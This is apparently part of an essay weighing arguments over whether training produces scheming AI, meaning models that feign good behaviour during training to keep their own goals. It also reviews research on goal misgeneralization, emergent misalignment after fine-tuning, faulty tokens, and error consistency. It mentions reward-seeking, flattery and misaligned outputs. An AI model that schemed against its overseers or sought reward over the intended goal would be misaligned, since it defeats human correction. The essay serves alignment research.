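Suppose the training data lie on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, since we can take the shortest one and add comments or other code that does nothing. A program that memorises every point is longer and leaves less room for this filler. If we count programs of a fixed size, those that draw the line can therefore outnumber those that memorise the points, even though there seems to be only one way to continue the line and endless ways to memorise the points and do something else in between. This is the same redundancy argument as for random parameters, and counting this way no longer predicts overfitting. Hubinger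 concludes that the parody does not undermine a properly constructed count of schemers.

Belrose objects to counting algorithms instead of functions. Counting algorithms seems to assume that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs, that this algorithm is something like a circuit or a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape), and that we can count such algorithms separately from the network and its function. Belrose rejects all three assumptions and sees no reason why results about random programs should carry over to gradient descent. Hubinger would be happy to count over the parameters of real networks, but thinks nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it effectively.

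Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees with Belrose and Pope that counting functions gives practically no evidence of scheming. Turner thinks that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, and doubts that anyone has made such an argument. (Turner's criticism covers language models that developers pretrain and then lightly adjust. It doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.)

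The parameter-function map avoids Belrose's first worry, at least for predicting behaviour. P(f) counts every parameter setting that computes f, whether or not any of them corresponds to a recognisable algorithm. We can therefore ask how much of parameter space produces A and how much produces B without deciding what either network is "really" doing internally.

Comparing algorithms has an exact meaning in one setting. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) considers a universal Turing machine that reads another machine's code from a tape and runs it, but misreads each entry with some probability. Varying these probabilities gives a continuous space of "noisy programs", in which ordinary programs are single points. The loss rises steeply in directions where misreading an entry often changes the final answer, and stays nearly flat where the program can correct the error. The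 loss can therefore have different shapes around two programs that always give the same answers, and a Bayesian learner with a prior over noisy programs can favour one of them.

This supports Hubinger's view that functions leave something out. The theory also takes its inputs from the training distribution, so programs for A and for B would both be perfect solutions. Which one the learner is more likely to reach would depend partly on how well each tolerates errors. But every point in this space is a program by construction, so the result doesn't answer Belrose's question of whether a trained network has a determinate algorithm.

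Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals in the sense that B requires. They expect a network to learn many habits that different contexts trigger. People may or may not find it convenient to summarise these habits as a goal. They argue that a separate "goal slot" that could hold any objective would be inefficient, because the rest of the network would have to keep information that is useless for its actual task.

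They add that an explicit objective inside a system may not govern what the system does. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each one with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that a planner choosing from a huge number of plans would pick one that fools the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. If this is right, an agent could have a simple internal objective and still behave in the missing block in a way that fits neither A nor B.

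### A count that allows for length

Another comment under Belrose and Pope's essay tries to combine counting with simplicity. The specification "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops at "the goal is" and treats the random bits that follow as its goal, it will nearly always get a goal nobody intended.

We can put this in the terms of the table. Let a be the number of bits needed to name the intended goal, and e the number of extra bits that B needs for its reasoning. Suppose there are 2^g objectives whose names take g bits each, and all of them would lead to scheming. Each version of B then has weight 2^(−(g+e)). Adding up all 2^g of them gives 2^(−e), so

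(all versions of B) / A = 2^(a − e).

The length of the objective's name no longer affects the comparison. In the table, a is 30 and e is 20, so all the versions of B together are about 1,000 times as probable as A, even though A is about 1,000 times as probable as the single version listed there. If only one objective in 1,000 made it worthwhile to behave well in training, A and the combined versions of B would be about equally probable.

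The overfitting argument fails, but the same calculation shows why that doesn't refute this version. Overfitting a random scatter of examples takes a long record of which inputs were in the training set, and B needs no such record. Carlsmith made a similar reply to Belrose and Pope. A schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so a bias that prevents overfitting needn't prevent scheming. If that bias is towards simplicity, we still have to ask how simple schemers are.

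The formula has two weak points. It treats A as a single policy, although "what the company asked for" could extend to new situations in several acceptable ways, each of which would add to A's side. It also assumes that networks assign probability the way random programs do, which Bushnaq could not prove for any architecture.

### Fifty parameters or fifty bits

To assess how large a, the complexity of specifying the intended goal, is, Carlsmith first separates several meanings of "simple". Hubinger's measure is roughly the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language like Python. Carlsmith prefers *parameter simplicity*, the number of parameters that the network uses for the algorithm. Using fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which could earn a higher reward, and this gives a reason to expect SGD to favor algorithms that are simple in this sense. There is no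 such reason for "trivial" simplicity, which means high prior probability.

Carlsmith then makes a rough estimate for a model with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving out honesty would therefore save at most a millionth of the model's parameters. And a schemer couldn't leave out the concept, since it has to understand what its trainers want in order to pretend to want it.

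A simpler goal could reduce the number of parameters needed only in the connection between a concept and the agent's motivation, which researchers call a "pointer" to the concept. Suppose a trillion-parameter model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each one a unique label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the intended goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest goal that leads to scheming, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith offers this as a guide to intuition, and adds that a complex concept may be no harder to point to than a simple one.

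Whether 50 is small depends on how simplicity influences training. If SGD freed 50 parameters out of a trillion, reward would barely increase. But if training selects functions with probability proportional to 2^(−K), a difference of 50 bits multiplies the odds by about 10^15. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that training works this way, but the argument from simplicity relies on that assumption. So someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 at full strength can't dismiss the advantage as small.

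The extra complexity that scheming may require deserves equal weight, though. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary text, so if scheming takes even one extra line of code, e is larger than a and the advantage disappears. Carlsmith also suspects that scheming needs extra parameters, because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, while a system that simply wants to do its job doesn't.

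The reasoning also takes time to run. Carlsmith treats this separately from description length, because a bias towards fast algorithms could work against scheming even where a bias towards short ones favours it. Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming. They describe modern networks as behaving like collections of shallower networks, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to carry out. They also point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

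The first reason is much weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they act. The second seems too broad, since any agent that follows instructions must react sharply to small differences, such as the word "not" in "do not pay this invoice". Both reasons make B somewhat less likely, but neither gives us a number to compare with a.

Carlsmith also doubts that SGD has a very strong preference for simple goals. If it picked the simplest possible long-term goal regardless of how training went, an agent whose training was all about gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith expects goals to have more to do with what was prominent in training. But prominence would also favour the intended goal, and reward itself, over unrelated goals that lead to scheming.

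A strong simplicity bias would also weaken the motive to scheme. An agent schemes in training partly to keep its goal from changing. If SGD keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones anyway, scheming doesn't protect it.

### What volume measurements could settle

Measurements of random networks show that a prior treating all functions as equally likely is badly wrong for ordinary networks, so Belrose and Pope, Hubinger, and Turner are right to reject counts based on it. But the measurements don't show how much probability belongs to A or B, because both are policies that only large, capable networks could carry out, and no random draw has ever produced one.

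A more direct test would train one network to follow A and another to follow B, then compare the volumes of parameter space around them. Scherlis and Belrose have a method for estimating such volumes, but it measures only the region around one network, whereas P(f) adds up all the regions where networks compute f, and B covers many functions with different objectives. Its estimates may also be off by millions of orders of magnitude, which is far too much to detect the 50-bit difference in Carlsmith's example, equal to only 15 orders of magnitude. Comparisons between similar networks may be more accurate than separate estimates, but nobody has shown that they can detect a difference that small.

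### Goals that trained agents turn out to have

Researchers can also train agents in environments where two goals call for the same actions, then see which goal the agents pursue when the goals call for different actions. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an example from Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Countless strange policies would also have fitted the changed training data, but the agent learned the intended one.

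*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same kind of result for other small games. On levels where the intended goal and a proxy call for the same behaviour, agents scored well under almost all training conditions. On levels that separate the two goals, agents that scored poorly on the intended goal still scored well on the proxy, although the researchers never used the proxy in training. These agents had learned B in its proxy form and remained competent in the new situations, where D would not be.

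*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a broader test of whether untrained behaviour is coherent. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and gave some agents a second stage of training with a different target. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been targets, made 276 pairs.

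Nothing in training required an agent's choices between these objects to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the others. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get about half. So 24 numbers summarise most of an agent's 276 preferences, which counts strongly against D in this environment. It is weaker evidence that the agents have objectives in the sense of B, because a network that responds more strongly to crosses than to rings, and more strongly to red than to black, would produce a consistent ranking without any planning about goals.

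The experiment also shows that a preference for short descriptions is little help in predicting which coherent policy a network will learn. After training on a red cross, "go to crosses" and "go to red things" are equally short. The agents tended to go by shape more than by colour, as image networks had done in earlier studies. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Hubinger's example was a classifier that always goes by colour, so the preference for shape or colour apparently depends on the network and the task. The agents also preferred objects that resembled their training targets, which fits Carlsmith's expectation about prominence, though an agent in a maze cannot pursue anything like hydrogen.

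For more capable systems, recent work adds candidates for B that involve less reasoning than scheming. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because its goal is simple and it requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer has to work out that earning reward now will serve some other goal later, whereas a reward-seeker wants the reward itself, so its entry for reasoning in the table would be lower. Redwood Research argues that the same two properties also make a wider family of "fitness-seeking" motivations plausible.

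*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that training will select A instead. Developers' feedback contains mistakes, but it may be close enough to what they intended that the simplest way to fit it is to adopt the intended behaviour. The paper cites the parameter-function map in support, and conjectures that pretrained language models may correct errors in the feedback in the process of finding a simple fit.

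That seems plausible for mistakes that follow no pattern, since each one would need its own exception, but less plausible for systematic mistakes. If the people giving feedback reliably prefer flattering answers, "say what they will approve of" is a short rule that fits the data better than the intended rule. On the compression account that Marty and colleagues tested, more data of this kind would eventually favour the flattering rule even if it took longer to describe than the intended rule.

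The preferences of the agents in Brown and Young's mazes depended on their training history, which is a problem for all of these calculations. Features of the first target kept their value after the second stage, even when the second target didn't have them. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature gained value and the agents learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences substantially.

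Random sampling can't reproduce this pattern. The order of the stages has no effect if we keep only the random networks that succeed at both, and the first stage has no effect if we keep all those that succeed at the second. The agents' preferences depended on both the first stage and the order, because their second stage began from the network that the first had produced.

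## Fine-tuned language models, where the starting point is not random

Companies train language models in stages, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning therefore starts from weights that already encode what the network learned in pretraining, so how often random parameters compute a function is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning will find it.

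The fine-tuning loss contains only the new examples, and what the model learned earlier survives only because the weights stay fairly close to where they were. If the new examples are all medical questions, every other prompt is untrained with respect to that loss, even if the developers trained the model on such prompts a month before. Applying Bayes' rule to the pooled data from all the stages would instead include the earlier examples as well.

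### Small changes to a pretrained model

Let w₀ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning. The simplest substitute for the random-parameter prior is a bell curve centred on them:

p(w) ∝ exp(−|w − w₀|² / 2σ²),

where |w − w₀| is the distance from the starting weights and σ sets how far the weights typically move. Relative to staying put, a change of length r costs r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, so squared distance takes over the role of description length. A change of 2σ costs about 3 bits and one of 6σ about 26. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows the right σ for SGD, and a distant solution could still be likely if a large region of weights computes it.

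In a linear model we can work out exactly what fine-tuning does elsewhere. Suppose the output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features that the pretrained model computes for prompt x, and fine-tuning changes only w. We train on one prompt x₁ until its output has changed by Δ. Gradient descent on the squared error moves w only in the direction of φ(x₁), and it ends at the shortest change that fits:

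w − w₀ = Δ φ(x₁) / |φ(x₁)|².

The output for any other prompt x then changes by

Δ × φ(x)·φ(x₁) / |φ(x₁)|².

So the new behaviour spreads to other prompts to the extent that the pretrained model already represents them like x₁.

Suppose one feature responds to every request for advice with strength 3, and another responds only to medical requests, with strength 1. A medical prompt then has features (3, 1) and a gardening prompt has (3, 0). Training on the medical prompt changes the gardening answer 9/10 as much as the medical answer. If we swap the two strengths, the gardening answer changes only 1/10 as much. "Change all advice" and "change medical advice" both fit the training data and are about equally short in English. But with the original strengths, producing the same change in the medical answer takes a weight change only a third as large through the general feature alone as through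 the medical feature alone, so "simple" here means close to what the model already represents strongly.

Real fine-tuning also changes the features, so the formula is only a rough guide. But some methods restrict the change enough to make its size easy to measure. *LoRA* freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix gets 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. An even simpler method adds a *steering vector*, one fixed list of numbers, to the network's internal activations on every input. The vector's magnitude needed to reach a given training loss can serve as a proxy for complexity.

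### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves or advocated wiping out humanity. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built more narrow datasets that cause the effect, including one of bad medical advice. They note that experts surveyed before the original publication had found the result highly unexpected.

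Nobody trained these models to misbehave on unrelated questions, so we can treat those questions as the untrained region. The narrow completion is a conditional policy that gives bad medical advice but leaves other answers unchanged, while the general completion gives bad answers everywhere. Earlier training taught the models to behave well on ordinary questions, so a learner that conditioned on all of its training data would have to reject the general completion. But fine-tuning often produces something close to it.

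Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave them the general version. To get a narrow one, they added a penalty to the loss for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. This worked, so the network can represent the narrow completion. They then compared steering vectors and LoRA adapters of both kinds on two measures:

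- *Efficiency* is how low a training loss the change reaches for its size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
- *Stability* is how well the solution survives when one disturbs the learned weights, for example with random noise. The general solution got worse more slowly.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) likewise describes the main result as the general solution's consistently lower loss. A stable solution also occupies more volume in parameter space, because it tolerates noise. This is the most direct evidence in a language model that a general rule can be easier for the network to implement than the same rule limited to a narrow set of inputs. However, the narrow solution had to satisfy an extra demand during training, which may account for part of its higher loss.

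In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raise the rate and could move the weights from one minimum to another. They wanted to find a pair of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved clearly better on other questions. The largest such difference in behaviour was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more samples. In most of their settings, broad misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. The result fits the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but they point out that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

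### Answer length, data format and lost ability

Some of the reported effects come from superficial properties of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage reproduced emergent misalignment. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again after the safe training.

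Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than claimed. Their length result mainly weakens the evidence for the quick and lasting cure, though, since the misalignment itself appeared without it. They also found that an abrupt turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared only in the first stage, so the turn isn't a reliable sign of the change in behaviour.

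Format matters more for the misalignment itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. Models trained on the advice versions misbehaved more on the standard test questions, which are also ordinary chat, and changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This is consistent with the behaviour spreading according to how similarly the pretrained model represents two prompts, because format is a large part of that similarity. Format shouldn't matter this much if the fine-tuned models had learned something as abstract as "be harmful".

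A damaged model can also look like a malicious one. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately from ability, refusals and whether the answers make sense. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour they computed

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

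so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the result ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so its high score may partly reflect damage. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8 may have a technical cause, because the LoRA adapters left the part that mixes information between positions untouched in 48 of its 64 layers.

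Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase, which suggests that the bad answers cause the effect, not fine-tuning on the topic alone. However, Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained one model on the highest-voted answers and another on the lowest-voted ones. Both became broadly misaligned, although the second was worse. Some of what looks like a general rule of misbehaviour may therefore be the loss of earlier safety training.

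### One bad character, or many separate changes

Several results count against the simplest version of a popular explanation, that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. Such a switch would be a very coherent way to fill in the model's behavior on inputs outside the fine-tuning data, since one short instruction would cover every prompt.

Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 chat prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. As the linear formula leads us to expect, prompts nearer the centre drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, whereas before fine-tuning there was almost no such pattern. This correlation makes prediction look easier than it is, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20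 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. When Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, they explained between 20% and 50% of the variance.

Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to act evil. Over four models, the average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instruction. They take this as evidence against a general persona. But the correlations with the instruction ranged from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another. In the model with −0.66, the instruction gave about the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't rule out a persona in every model.

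The internal changes also differ between datasets. Earlier work had reported that training on different bad datasets shifts a model's activations in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in a similar format. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

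Fine-tuned models can also behave differently despite having identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions. When Domingues and colleagues compared such pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours they measured differed by more than 0.20 in 68% of them, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset behind the original discovery, gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models but raised discrimination by 0.18.

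A model's distance from its training data, together with the type of data, still predicts a good part of its behaviour, so the completions aren't strictly incoherent. Two findings come closer to incoherence. Domingues and colleagues found that nonsensical answers became more common in every model they tested, by up to 27 percentage points. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, and found that the average harmfulness of a model's answers to the same question could vary by 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance didn't predict these swings, but a direction fitted to the model's scores on other prompts did so moderately well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. The swings therefore follow some pattern, though not one that anybody would call a policy.

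### Tokens that training hardly touched

Language models read text as *tokens*, chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and look up a list of numbers called an *embedding* for each one. Developers often build the vocabulary from text other than the training data, so some tokens almost never occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched a wide range of models for such tokens and typically confirmed that 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

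In most of these models, the input embedding e of an absent token gets no gradient at all. The only thing that can change it is *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks weights a little at every step:

e after T steps = (1 − ηλ)^T × e at the start,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, less than 1% of the embedding remains after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay it stays at its random starting value. Either way, the rest of the network receives a vector that carries no information about the text it stands for. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the same cause, too few occurrences for a stable embedding.

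Land and Bartolo asked OpenAI models older than GPT-4o to repeat strings of this kind. The models often produced other text and then could not tell it apart from the original, or they fell into repetition. These results look like incoherent filling, but part of the failure is trained behaviour. A token absent from the training data is never the right next token, so every training step pushes the model away from producing it, and "never output this token" is a short rule that fits the data perfectly.

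The network also could not have worked out the right answer by extending a rule, because which characters a token stands for is arbitrary. A person can state the rule "treat the same text alike however the computer splits it" in a few words, but to follow it the network has to learn a separate embedding for every token. Under-trained tokens therefore show what happens when a coherent completion needs information that training never supplied. They are weak evidence about which completion the network ends up with when it could compute either.

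*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists in recent models, under a much broader definition that counts a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In the ten models tested, between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary was faulty, although up to 29% of those tokens failed only the character count. For example, "fortawesome" is a single token, and a model given this token described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space in the middle, the model correctly described a library of icons. The first answer was wrong but fluent, so the odd behaviour lies in how the model processes the input.

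Tang and colleagues replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, which fixed 85% of them on average without changing any weights. The models already handled that text correctly but had failed to extend this behaviour to one particular encoding. With faulty tokens inserted into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% after the repair.

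### Falling back on pretraining

On unfamiliar inputs, a model can also follow a rule it learned at an earlier stage of training. In July 2026, users noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded strangely to messages that contained little more than a divider. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) suggests that the model was acting like a *base model*, one that has had only pretraining, and completing what looked like an unfinished text.

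The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) tested this with over 1,300 calls. Claude did most of the work. Three hyphens, which mark a section break in the formatting language Markdown, often produced an essay or a short story, while two hyphens, which mark nothing, did not. When the message was a file header ending in the word "post", some replies continued that word to make a longer label. With no other instructions, three hyphens led to a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls, but this fell to 0 of 24 when the model was told it was chatting with a user.

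These are informal measurements, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how often such messages occurred in training. Still, the pattern fits a conditional policy that no one intended, in which the model acts as an assistant when the input looks like a conversation and otherwise continues the document. The second rule needed almost no extra description because the model had already learned it in pretraining. Ten identical messages produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens, so a single short rule can produce output that varies enormously in length.

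### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this kind of variation. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave a fixed model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. They call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose a question has four options, each answer is written as a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and error is the squared distance from the correct answer. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that guesses at random has an average error of 1.5, half of it variance, so its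 error-incoherence is 0.5.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. In every case, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but no more consistent or slightly less so on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, though an agent that has already acted in the world often can't go back and try again.

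Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, we would be less likely to see the agent in the bill-paying example that quietly works towards its own objective, at least on long tasks that require many correct steps. But the experiments don't test how networks behave on inputs that training never reached. The tasks were standard benchmarks with known answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives for these tasks were not badly specified, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal.

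Their measure also doesn't capture incoherence in the sense of a completion that follows no rule. A network that filled a missing block with a fixed table of coin flips would give the same answer each time it saw a given input, so all of its errors would count as bias. A scheming agent's errors could count as bias too. Telling the two apart would require comparing answers across different inputs, as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects.

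Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They write that systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all possible dynamical systems, so a random draw would never produce one. This argument has the same weakness as predicting overfitting by counting functions, because training doesn't draw from all possible systems with equal probability.
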